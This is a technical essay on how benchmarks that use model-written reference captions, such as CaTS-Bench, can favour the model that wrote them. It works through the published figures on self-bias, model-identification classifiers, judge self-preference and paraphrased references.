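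The result does not hold for every model. Finetuning lowered SmolVLM's accuracy on means from 47.6% to 43.3%. For LLaVA, the two versions of the paper by Zhou and colleagues give different results. Accuracy rose from 64% to 83% against the synthetic references in the first version, but only from 49% to 50% in the published one. Zhou and colleagues say that overconfidence about statistics varies by model, and these results support that. The Malawi caption shows that copied content can be false, but one caption isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

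### Whether people can tell the captions apart

This matters less if the oracle has no distinctive style. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could tell Gemini's captions from human ones. They showed 35 participants 11 captions each, about half of them by Gemini, and asked who or what had written each one. The participants were right 41.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this essentially random and conclude that the captions are indistinguishable.

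The number doesn't fit random guessing well. The study has 35 × 11 = 385 judgments. If they are independent and each has a 50% chance of being right, the standard error of the overall proportion is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 385) = 0.0255.

The observed proportion is 0.089 below one half, or about 3.5 standard errors. Guessing would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 2,000 studies. On this calculation, people could tell the two kinds of caption apart but tended to label them the wrong way round. Reversing every answer would have made 58.9% of them correct.

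A preference for one label would not explain the result by itself. If five of the 11 captions were human-written, a participant who always answered "human" would be right 45.5% of the time, which is above 41.1%.

The calculation assumes that all the answers are independent, but one person's 11 answers depend on the same idea of what AI writing looks like. If those answers had a correlation of about 0.2, the gap would shrink to about 2 standard errors. The choice of captions could matter even more. If all 35 people judged the same 11 captions, one stiffly written human caption could fool most of them, and a correlation of only 0.06 between judgments of the same caption would shrink the gap just as much. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many different captions they used or how people did on each one, so the evidence for systematic mislabelling is suggestive at best.

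In either case, the study doesn't establish that Gemini lacks a style. If the mislabelling was real, people notice differences between the two kinds of caption. If it was an accident of sampling, the participants couldn't tell a model's captions from a human's, but a benchmark with a single oracle should be tested for whether Gemini's text differs from other models' text. In the first version, Zhou and colleagues took the result as "no evidence of oracle-specific bias", but the study can't support that conclusion because it included no captions from any other model.

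People may also be poorly suited to detecting differences in style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers used vocabulary and grammar to reliably distinguish human-written from model-written text in short samples. BLEU likewise counts word sequences that a human reader would not count.

### Repetition within the captions

Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs that Gemini writes to a template. They used embedding models to compare about 8 million pairs of synthetic captions, and counted a pair as near-duplicates if its cosine similarity was above 0.95. On average, 2.30% of synthetic pairs were near-duplicates, which they describe as rare, compared with 0.15% of pairs of human-rewritten captions.

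Near-duplicates were about 15 times as common in the oracle's captions. The true ratio is slightly higher, because the 2.30% is an average over the nine embedding models in the paper's first version. The published comparison lists only eight of them, and their synthetic average is 2.59%. The level depends heavily on the choice of embedding model, with individual rates ranging from 0.20% to 8.29%. But with all eight models, there were more near-duplicates among the synthetic captions.

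The two sets also cover different data, since only the synthetic one includes air quality. Pairs of air quality captions make up about 5% of all synthetic pairs. If half of them were near-duplicates, they would account for nearly the whole difference. Half seems like a lot for a domain with over 30 kinds of measurement, but the published averages can't rule it out. Comparing only the 1,746 windows that have both kinds of caption would settle whether air quality explains the difference.

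Average similarity over the same eight embedding models is 0.434 for both sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally varied, because the average depends mostly on subject matter and could easily fail to reveal a habit of phrasing. Two synthetic captions have an average similarity of 0.67 when they come from the same domain and 0.39 when they come from different domains.

Comparisons between writers are more revealing. Using one embedding model and 500 captions from each source, Zhou and colleagues found these average similarities:

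| | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.389 | 0.341 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4o | 0.341 | 0.414 | 0.321 |
| Gemini | 0.336 | 0.321 | 0.372 |

The gaps are modest, as Zhou and colleagues emphasize, but captions from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble captions from the other sources, and the lowest similarity is between the two language models. If the three sources covered a similar mix of series, distinct habits of wording or content would produce this pattern. In a similar comparison on captions of stock prices, though, Gemini's captions were about as close to human ones (0.603) as to each other (0.601).

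The last measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words or word sequences in a text divided by the total number. For single words it is 0.0288 in the synthetic captions and 0.0472 in the human ones. For five-word sequences it is 0.605 and 0.834, respectively. A higher ratio means less repetition, so the human captions look more varied at both lengths.

But the ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, and the synthetic set has 2.3 times as many captions as the human set. As a rule of thumb, vocabulary grows with roughly the square root of a text's length. If the two kinds of caption are about equally long, cutting the synthetic set to the size of the human one would raise its single-word ratio to about 0.044, which would remove most of the gap.

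Set size alone does not explain the result for five-word sequences. Keeping a random 1,746 of the synthetic captions could raise the ratio to at most about 0.83, and only if no sequence occurred more than twice in the full set. Stock phrases recur far more often, so the real figure would be lower. Gemini probably reuses longer phrases more than the human editors do, unless the different mix of domains explains the difference. BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words, is sensitive to this kind of repetition.

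Zhou and colleagues also counted keywords to compare the content of the two sets, but the published counts for human captions can't be right. They report 3,184 human captions that mention an average or similar measure, although the set has only 1,746 captions. The counts for maxima and extremes, 1,487 and 2,966, are identical to those for the synthetic captions.

### Classifiers that identify the writer

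In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether models have recognizable habits. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They finetuned a text embedding model on 10,000 responses per model to predict which model wrote a response, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

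These were open-ended chat responses, and a caption of four or five sentences leaves less room for a model's habits. But in a related test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words.

Sun and colleagues then altered the texts to find out where the signal was. Shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal comes from which words a model uses, regardless of order. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another language model rephrased or translated the responses, and well above chance even when they were summarized. Sun and colleagues infer that meaning also carries some of the signal. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also states that a model can often be identified from its text, but notes that such methods do not always transfer from one language to another.

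Image captions are a closer parallel to CaTS-Bench. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL describe 10,000 images, using three prompts that asked for increasing detail. A classifier identified the captioning model 99.5% of the time. Gemini tended to mention camera angle, Claude the lighting and atmosphere, and GPT-4o the main objects and their layout.

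To separate these choices from phrasing, Tao and colleagues reduced the captions of three models to keywords. The classifier still identified the right model 92.9% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When a Qwen2.5 model paraphrased the full captions instead, accuracy was about 96% to 98%. Keywords still partly reflect vocabulary, since two models may use different words for the same object. But accuracy this high from keywords alone is good evidence that models differ in what they describe. If this also holds for time series, rewording an oracle's captions would leave much of its influence in place.

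Time series captions may be less distinctive than photograph captions, because a short series offers fewer things to mention and the CaTS-Bench prompts prescribe much of the content. Zhou and colleagues could check this with captions they already have, since 20 systems described the same 1,746 windows. A classifier trained only on lists of the facts in each caption would show how well the choice of content alone identifies the writer.

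A classifier can identify a model from small cues that hardly affect a similarity score, so an easily identified model doesn't necessarily score higher. Sun and colleagues' overlap figures are more relevant to scoring because they use ROUGE-L, one of the metrics in CaTS-Bench. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt had an average ROUGE-L of 0.414, compared with 0.256 for responses by different models. In open-ended chat, at least, a model's text is much closer by this measure to its own alternative answers than to another model's.

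## How much a model gains from references that resemble its own text

Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that an oracle should score higher against references it wrote than against anyone else's. Measuring this advantage in points requires separating it from everything else that raises a score, such as references that are easy for every model to match.

### A formula for self-bias

Self-bias is the advantage that a model has on a benchmark that it wrote or grades itself. Write own(m) for model m's score on the oracle's benchmark, and ind(m) for its score by an independent standard, such as references that people wrote. For the oracle o,

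self-bias = [own(o) − ind(o)] − average of [own(m) − ind(m)] over the other models m.

Suppose the oracle scores 70 on its own benchmark and 60 by the independent standard, while the other models average 8 points higher on the oracle's benchmark than by the independent standard. The oracle gains 10 points, but 8 of them reflect an easier benchmark, so its self-bias is 2 points.

The formula works only if the oracle had no influence on the independent standard. The other models shouldn't resemble the oracle, because any that do will also gain, making the bias look smaller than it is.

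### Bias from writing the questions or the answer key

Most published measurements of self-bias are not about references. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 passages for each pair of languages, such as Bemba and English, and all three models translated them. Self-bias here is a model's average rank among the three on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. The best rank is 1, so a negative number means a model does better on its own benchmark.

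Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the passages by grading the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program that needs no reference translation. For translation into English, self-bias was −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT and −0.093 for Claude. When each model also graded the translations of its own passages, the figures became −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550. Grading therefore accounts for most of Claude's self-bias but only about a fifth of GPT's. When the models did both the writing and the grading, each ranked itself first.

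Xu and colleagues attribute the first effect to the models' habits. Each model's passages, even on different topics, resembled one another more than they resembled other models' passages, and a model seems to translate text in its own style more easily. CaTS-Bench has no equivalent of this effect, because its inputs are real measurements. The translation results also provide no evidence about references, because the scoring used none.

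Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) come a little closer to measuring this gain in *SILENCER*. They had seven models write test questions and their answer keys. To calculate a model's self-bias, they divided its accuracy on its own benchmark by the average accuracy of all seven models, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. For example, a model that gets 66% right on the human-made benchmark when the average is 60% has a ratio of 1.10 there. If its ratio on its own benchmark is 1.20, its self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

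They then changed one ingredient at a time:

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key matters most because a model taking the test tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the key. This doesn't carry over well to reference captions, although an answer key is the nearest thing here to one. The manual check of CaTS-Bench found few errors in Gemini's captions, so shared mistakes should matter much less there. The answer to a maths problem also has almost no style, whereas a caption's wording is most of what BLEU compares. The small figures for wording measure the effect of how a question is phrased, so they are no reason to expect a small effect when the model phrases the answer.

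The independent standard also caused problems. Some models did relatively worse on nearly all the model-written benchmarks, including their own. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the human-made questions in training, which inflated their scores on the independent standard and hid any self-bias.

### Bias from grading

Other studies use models to grade captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Every model then graded all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written references and once without, which gave about 1.3 million scores.

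A model might score its own captions highly because they are good, or because it scores all captions highly. To account for both, Koyama and colleagues standardized the average scores twice, first for each judge and then for each caption writer. The result measures how far a judge's score for a writer differs from the other judges' scores for that writer, in standard deviations. All 12 models scored their own captions higher than this adjustment would predict. With references, the difference was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

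These figures can be large even when the biases are small. Among 12 standardized values, none can exceed about 3.3, a limit reached when 11 are equal and one is higher. InternVL's 3.02 is near that limit, which means InternVL scored its own captions very differently from every other judge. It may still have added only a few points, if the other judges nearly agreed.

In one example, Gemini gave a perfect score to its own caption about a beekeeper, although the photograph contained neither a beekeeper nor beehives. Koyama and colleagues also found favouritism within model families. For instance, the older LLaVA-1.5 overrated two later LLaVA models that reuse parts of its training. For text, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly reports that models tend to score their own responses higher than separate "gold" judgments do, and that larger models show less of this bias.

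All of this concerns models used as judges. In CaTS-Bench, Gemini extracts the statistics stated in a caption but doesn't rate the caption's quality, so this kind of favouritism can have little effect on the scores.

A metric can also favour particular models when no language model wrote the references or did the grading. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators made 6,522 comparisons between pairs of detailed image descriptions by 14 models and by people. Cheng and colleagues then replaced each human verdict with a metric's and recalculated how often each model won. With METEOR, which used human-written references, the models' win rates differed from those based on human verdicts by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 points with GPT-4o as a judge.

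METEOR agreed with the annotators on 57.6% of individual pairs, not far below GPT-4o's 62.8% but slightly less than the 58.5% achieved by choosing the longer description. METEOR's errors tended to favour the same models, so they didn't cancel out, and its ranking of the models correlated at only 0.785 with the human ranking. GPT-4o's ranking reached 0.930, or 0.943 when it was also given the references.

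Cheng and colleagues thus show that a metric can give models quite inaccurate scores even without an oracle. The formula for self-bias removes much of this error because the same metric produces both scores in each bracket. For example, if METEOR gives higher scores to Gemini's long sentences, it will do so with either set of references.

### The same captions against two sets of references

CaTS-Bench allows a direct comparison of references. Zhou and colleagues scored the same candidate captions, for the same 1,746 series, against both Gemini's captions and the human-rewritten ones. Only the references differ, so they must account for any change in a model's score. These are the BLEU scores of seven of the 20 systems:

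| Candidate | Human-rewritten references | Synthetic references | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (the oracle) | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 1.53 |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.059 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.086 | 0.137 | 0.051 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 1.25 |
| Idefics 2, untuned | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 1.77 |
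| Idefics 2, finetuned on Gemini's captions | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.147 | 2.12 |

Every system gains, including those with no connection to Gemini. The oracle gains 0.060, almost the same as InternVL 2.5 38B, an open model with no known link to Gemini. Comparing only these two would suggest that writing the references gave the oracle no advantage.

Fourteen of the 20 systems, including Gemini, had no finetuning on Gemini's captions. The other 13 gain 0.034 on average, so Gemini's self-bias under the formula is 0.026. That isn't trivial on this scale, since Gemini leads GPT-4o by only 0.023 with the human-rewritten references.

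The relative gains, however, suggest no self-bias. Gemini's score rises by 53%, and the scores of the other 13 models rise by 54% on average. The two calculations give different results because Gemini starts with the highest BLEU of the 14. If synthetic references raise every model's score by the same proportion, perhaps because they reuse the same phrases more often, a model that starts with a higher score will gain more points without any favouritism. But the effect may not be exactly proportional, so the BLEU scores are compatible with a self-bias anywhere from about zero to 0.026.

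The other metrics look similar. Gemini gains more than any of the other 13 models on ROUGE-L, METEOR and DeBERTa score, but its lead over InternVL 2.5 38B is never more than 0.005. The formula gives a self-bias of 0.018 on ROUGE-L, 0.026 on METEOR, 0.006 on DeBERTa score and 0.004 on SimCSE. The embedding scores vary less between models, so a smaller number doesn't necessarily mean a less important bias. On numeric fidelity, InternVL 2.5 38B and Claude 3 Haiku both gain more than Gemini.

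The advantage shows little sign of extending to Google's other models. Gemma 3 27B gains less than most, as the table shows. The first version of the benchmark also included Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose BLEU rose only from 0.069 to 0.088, while Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 0.064 to 0.112. That comparison is weaker because Zhou and colleagues then had human-edited captions for only four domains and compared them with synthetic captions from all eleven, so some of each change may come from the different data. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gain of the four proprietary models, and a strong family advantage would probably have produced a larger one.

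### Human references that began as model drafts

The human-rewritten captions are not fully independent of the models. Editors started from drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and a large Llama 3 model, and their changes ranged from light corrections to nearly complete rewriting. Any trace of Gemini's writing that survived the editing also raises Gemini's score against the human-rewritten references. The formula subtracts that score, so it gives the oracle's advantage with synthetic references minus its remaining advantage with human-rewritten ones. If the editors had left a set of Gemini drafts unchanged, the formula would give zero however biased the references were.

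Evidence from translation suggests that edited text keeps such traces. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 Hindi translations that people made by correcting an older translation system's output. It compares texts by translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by length. The corrected translations were closer to the older system's output, with an average edit rate of 0.426, than to the output of GPT-OSS 120B, a language model that wasn't used to produce them, with an average of 0.517.

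According to *StalePO*, methods that produced better translations moved further from the corrected references and scored worse against them. That is hard to explain if the references were just good Hindi and the older system just translated more as people do. The effect probably depends on the metric. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites earlier work on spoken-language translation in which edited references seemed to inflate BLEU but not COMET, a metric trained on human ratings.

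The CaTS-Bench scores weakly suggest the same effect. If the human-rewritten captions still resemble the drafts, models from the families that wrote the drafts should already score well against them and gain less from a switch to synthetic references. Four of the 13 comparison systems belong to those families: GPT-4o, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Their BLEU scores rise by 18% to 42% (31% on average), while those of the other nine rise by 38% to 83% (65% on average).

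Gemini also wrote drafts, so the other models that wrote drafts are arguably the fairest comparison. They gain 0.023 BLEU on average and Gemini gains 0.060, which puts Gemini's self-bias at 0.037 instead of the earlier 0.026. Gemini's ratio of 1.53 is also well above this group's 1.31, whereas it was average in the earlier comparison.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The grouping came from looking at the scores, and it rests on four systems, two of which are the same model in different sizes. It also fits the first version of the benchmark less well, where Llama 3.2 Vision gained 64%, about as much as models that wrote no drafts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote none, gained only 28%. A better test would use a record of which model drafted each caption, if the team kept one. Gemini's score on captions based on other models' drafts would then be a cleaner standard, although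 even those drafts came from much the same prompt.

### The larger gain from training on the oracle's captions

The finetuned Idefics 2 benefits most clearly from the synthetic references. Its BLEU rises by 0.147, more than twice the oracle's gain, and its ratio of 2.12 is the highest of all 20 systems. The same formula, with the 13 untuned systems as the comparison, gives it an advantage of 0.113.

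Idefics 2 imitates Gemini but gains more than Gemini does, probably because Gemini writes differently as a candidate, with other instructions and without the window's statistics. Idefics 2 was trained on the captions that Gemini wrote as the oracle, so its captions can resemble the references more closely than Gemini's candidate captions do.

The choice of references also changes how effective the finetuning appears. Finetuning raised the BLEU of Idefics 2 by 0.216 against the synthetic references but by 0.096 against the human-rewritten ones. For QwenVL, the increases were 0.071 and 0.030. Both models therefore improved less than half as much against the human-rewritten references. The improvement is still large for Idefics 2, whose score against those references nearly quadrupled. Finetuning LLaVA barely changed its BLEU against either set, and its gain from the synthetic references rose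 only from 0.024 to 0.026.

This can change how two models compare on METEOR. Gemini and the finetuned Idefics 2 score almost the same with human-rewritten references (0.304 and 0.303), but Idefics 2 leads by 0.427 to 0.378 with synthetic ones. Switching to synthetic references raises the two models' numeric fidelity by similar amounts, 0.038 for Gemini and 0.043 for Idefics 2, and Gemini stays slightly ahead. The finetuned model's extra gain on METEOR therefore seems to come mainly from wording and from facts that aren't numbers.

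### An earlier case in summarization

CaTS-Bench has no human ratings of these captions, so it can't show whether the imitator's higher scores correspond to better writing. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings for news summaries in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*. They trained BART, a small model with about 350 million parameters, on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, then trained copies of it further in different ways. One copy imitated more summaries by GPT-3.5, and another imitated summaries by GPT-4. A third was given several summaries of each article and learned to assign a higher probability to those that GPT-4 ranked higher.

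Liu and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. They took the references from each of the larger models in turn.

| Summarizer | GPT-4's summaries as references | GPT-3.5's summaries as references |
|---|---|---|
| BART with its original training | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| BART imitating GPT-3.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| BART imitating GPT-4 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
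| BART trained on GPT-4's rankings | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.4 | – |

Imitating GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 raised the score by 3.7 points when GPT-4 wrote the references, but made almost no difference when GPT-3.5 wrote them. A general improvement in summarizing should have raised both scores. Idefics 2 showed the same pattern, and here it took at most about a thousand further training examples to produce.

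The small imitator also looks as good as GPT-3.5 when scored against GPT-4's references, but readers preferred GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues compared 50 pairs of summaries and preferred GPT-3.5's in 32, the imitator's in 15 and neither in 3. Paid annotators judged 100 pairs and favoured GPT-3.5 by 59 to 38.

The comparison between two of the small models counts even more against scoring by resemblance. The copy trained on GPT-4's rankings scored 4.6 points lower than the imitator against GPT-4's summaries, yet the experts preferred its summaries in 33 of 50 pairs and the imitator's in only 11. Any two experts agreed only 55% of the time, but that noise would tend to pull the result towards an even split, so it can't easily explain a three-to-one margin.

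Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 preferred another small model, trained on Llama 2's summaries, to GPT-3.5, but the experts slightly favoured GPT-3.5, by 25 pairs to 22. GPT-4 also changed its verdict about half the time when the two summaries swapped places in the prompt. Liu and colleagues concluded that summaries by large models are better training material than the dataset's original references. However, they advised against relying only on language models to evaluate systems, especially systems of similar quality.

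## Rewriting the references in other styles

Comparing Gemini's captions with human-rewritten ones can't separate the effect of Gemini's wording from that of its choice of facts, because the editors were free to change both. In a paraphrase test, another writer tries to reword each reference without changing the facts it states, and a program rescores the same candidate captions against the new text. If the facts stay the same, any change in a candidate's score comes from the wording.

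In the museum example, "Visitors climbed …" had a ROUGE-L of 0.82. Replacing the reference with "Attendance peaked …", which gives the same facts, would lower that score to 0.29.

Scores can fall like this without any bias towards the oracle. A writer who has to avoid the original phrasing will pass over the most natural words, which most candidates probably used too, so every candidate can lose points, whoever wrote the originals. Bias would appear as an extra loss for the oracle, which the self-bias formula measures if the reworded references serve as the independent standard.

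### The origin in machine translation

Researchers have used paraphrases to evaluate machine translation since at least 2006, mostly as additional references, so that a good translation is more likely to match one. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, instead replaced the original references with paraphrases. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source language, a style known as translationese. Freitag and colleagues suspected that references in this style favour systems that translate phrase by phrase over systems that write more natural German.

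They first asked linguists to paraphrase 100 reference sentences. The linguists changed little, and the scores barely moved. The team then told them to paraphrase "as much as possible" by noting the key concepts, writing a new version without looking at the original, and then changing any phrases that were still too similar.

With these references, the BLEU of the system that human raters liked best fell from 43.6 to 15.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but the ranking of systems by BLEU moved closer to the human ranking. Across the 22 systems that entered a 2019 English-to-German competition, Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means about eight more of the 231 pairs were in the right order. The improvement was clearer among the best seven systems, where the raters' favourite had the sixth-highest BLEU with the ordinary reference and the highest with the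 reworded one.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own. One was trained only on human translations, and the other two used extra German text to make their output more natural. Human raters preferred those two, but the first had the highest BLEU score against the ordinary reference, with 39.4 compared to 37.9 and 34.6. Against the reworded reference, the BLEU ranking of all three matched the raters', though the scores were close, at 12.9, 12.7 and 12.5.

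The matching word sequences help explain the change. With the ordinary reference, the favourite system's most common four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the reworded reference, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Raters judged the paraphrases less accurate than the original references. They gave the two sets of originals 85.3 and 86.7 out of 100 for accuracy, and the paraphrases 81.8 and 80.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arises because a restructured sentence is harder to check against its source.

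With captions too, a mild rewording can leave a bias in place, so finding no effect is weak evidence unless the rewritten references are very different from the originals. Freitag and colleagues could call the new ranking better only because they had human ratings to compare it with. CaTS-Bench has no human ratings of its candidates' captions, so a paraphrase test there can show that wording matters but not which ranking is right.

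### Paraphrases written by models

Freitag and colleagues relied on linguists because the automatic paraphrasers of 2020 mostly made local changes. In the same month, *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported that adding up to 20 automatic paraphrases to each reference only slightly improved BLEU's agreement with human judgments. Paraphrases written by people also brought limited gains, so the quality of the automatic paraphrasers was not the only obstacle.

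Language models made rewording easier, but the prompt still matters. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* that GPT-3.5 mostly replaced single words when simply asked to paraphrase a sentence. Ten instructions that were more specific, such as changing the order, structure or level of formality, raised the average distance between the rewordings from 0.032 to 0.049. Adding these versions as references improved the metrics' agreement with human judgments for translations, summaries and image captions.

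Adding new references does not remove a bias the way replacing the originals can. Tang and colleagues scored each candidate by its best match, so a candidate that resembles the original reference keeps its high score. In Freitag and colleagues' translation study, two ordinary and two reworded references together gave a τ of 0.75, below the 0.79 from a single reworded reference.

### The test on CaTS-Bench

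Zhou and colleagues ran a paraphrase test for the first version of CaTS-Bench, and the published version reprints the same scores. They took Gemini's captions from the agriculture, crime, demography and Walmart sales domains, which have 549 test captions in total. GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and Llama 90B each reworded the captions, which gave three new sets of references.

The prompt tells the paraphraser to keep all numbers, statistics, trends, comparisons and dates unchanged, but to change the style completely, using synonyms and different sentence structures, grammar and tone. This is closer to the linguists' second set of instructions than to a bare request to paraphrase. The paraphraser receives only the caption, so it cannot check its version against the data. Zhou and colleagues describe the results as semantically equivalent to the originals but report no check of this.

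They then rescored the captions of six candidates, none of them finetuned on Gemini's captions. These are the BLEU scores:

| Candidate | Gemini's original wording | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.1315 | 0.0820 | 0.0605 | 0.0710 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1048 | 0.0845 | 0.0578 | 0.0725 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1038 | 0.0693 | 0.0495 | 0.0605 |
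| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.1060 | 0.0795 | 0.0572 | 0.0793 |
| QwenVL | 0.0798 | 0.0483 | 0.0350 | 0.0453 |
| Idefics 2 | 0.0380 | 0.0243 | 0.0158 | 0.0183 |

Every candidate scores lower with every rewording. Averaged over the three rewordings, Gemini loses 0.060, which is 0.027 more than the 0.033 lost by the other five. This extra loss is almost the same as the self-bias of 0.026 from the comparison with human-rewritten references, although the two figures come from different domains and sets of candidates.

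The first version is a closer comparison because its human-edited captions come from the same four domains. Against those captions, Gemini's BLEU is 0.079, which is 0.052 lower than against references in its own original wording. The other five candidates lose 0.031 on average, so Gemini's extra loss is 0.021. Rewording alone therefore reduces Gemini's advantage at least as much as human editing does, even though the editors could also change the content. The simplest explanation is that most of Gemini's BLEU advantage, measured in points, comes from wording. However, some of the human-edited captions began as Gemini's drafts, which would make the 0.021 too low.

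The other text metrics fit this explanation. An advantage in wording should be largest on metrics that count shared words and small on metrics that compare meaning. Gemini's extra loss is 0.019 on ROUGE-L and 0.015 on METEOR, which count shared words, but only 0.001 on DeBERTa score, which compares meaning. On SimCSE, which also compares meaning, Gemini loses 0.004 less than the others do on average.

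### Who leads on BLEU

Gemini has the highest BLEU when the references keep its original wording and when Gemma paraphrases them. GPT-4o scores highest when GPT-4o paraphrases them, and Llama 3.2 Vision scores highest when Llama does. So when the paraphraser is also a candidate, or a larger relative of one, that candidate comes first.

The margins are very small, however. Gemini leads by 0.0255 with the original references, but GPT-4o leads Gemini by only 0.0025 with GPT-4o's wording. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 0.0027 with Gemma's wording, and Llama 3.2 Vision leads GPT-4o by 0.0068 with Llama's.

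Zhou and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. For a rough idea of the uncertainty, suppose that the difference between two candidates' BLEU varies from caption to caption with a standard deviation of 0.05. This value is a guess. The standard error of the average difference over 549 captions would then be

0.05 / √549 = 0.0021.

The leads of 0.0025 and 0.0027 would be only slightly larger than one standard error, so another sample of series could easily reverse them. Llama 3.2 Vision's lead would be about three standard errors, but it too would be doubtful if the standard deviation were 0.10.

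Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times for five models, on about 500 samples, and found variances often around 10⁻⁶, or standard deviations of about 0.001. These runs show how much the scores change when the same evaluation is repeated, but not how much they depend on which series are in the test set, which is the larger source of doubt here.

The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision is better evidence that the paraphraser's style matters. GPT-4o scores 0.0050 higher than Llama 3.2 Vision when GPT-4o paraphrases the references and 0.0068 lower when Llama does, a swing of 0.0118. References that were harder to match would lower both models' scores, and neither model's captions changed, so the swing must depend on how the two paraphrasers write. If both models benefit equally, each gains about 0.006 from a paraphraser of its own family, which is more than twice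 GPT-4o's lead over Gemini.

The same calculation gives a swing of 0.018 on ROUGE-L, 0.021 on METEOR, 0.005 on DeBERTa score and 0.001 on SimCSE, always in the same direction. These results are not independent confirmations, because the metrics are computed on the same captions. But an advantage in wording would again produce this pattern.

Gemma's wording doesn't seem to help Gemini in this way, although Google makes both models. Gemini's extra loss is 0.028 with Gemma's wording, 0.029 with Llama's and 0.024 with GPT-4o's.

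### Whether the paraphrases kept the numbers

Numeric fidelity is a simple check on the paraphrases because it ignores phrasing. The candidates' captions are fixed, so its scores would not change if the paraphrasers preserved every number and the scoring program extracted them all.

| Candidate | Gemini's original wording | GPT-4o's wording | Gemma's wording | Llama's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
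| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6802 | 0.6715 | 0.6578 | 0.6745 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6558 | 0.6773 | 0.6673 | 0.6673 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.6333 | 0.6383 | 0.6223 | 0.6285 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.6853 | 0.6890 | 0.6810 | 0.6915 |
| QwenVL | 0.4895 | 0.4098 | 0.4160 | 0.4470 |
| Idefics 2 | 0.4580 | 0.3893 | 0.4005 | 0.4198 |

The scores change when the references are rewritten in GPT-4o's wording. QwenVL's score falls from 0.4895 to 0.4098, and Idefics 2's falls by almost as much. The other four candidates' scores move by 0.022 or less, some upwards.

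The paraphrasers may have caused this by dropping, rounding or adding numbers. Suppose a reference has six numbers and a candidate matches three of them exactly, for a score of 0.59. If the paraphraser drops one of the matched numbers, the candidate matches two of five and its score falls to 0.49. If it drops an unmatched one, the candidate matches three of five and its score rises to 0.68. Random omissions would roughly cancel out over hundreds of captions, so they can't easily explain why two candidates score lower with all three paraphrasers.

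Instead, the missing numbers may be ones that weaker models tend to match. For example, many agriculture captions describe an index "(2015=100)". A weak model can repeat the 100 without analysing the series, while a paraphraser might write that 2015 is the base year and leave out the 100.

The extraction program is another possible cause. A paraphraser might turn "12" into "twelve", or a sales figure of 1,430,000 into "1.43 million". Either change preserves the fact but could prevent a match. The program also has to skip dates, and rewording a date may change whether the program recognizes the day number as part of it. If the program mistook some day numbers for data in the original captions, a candidate that repeated those dates would have earned credit that it would lose after the rewording.

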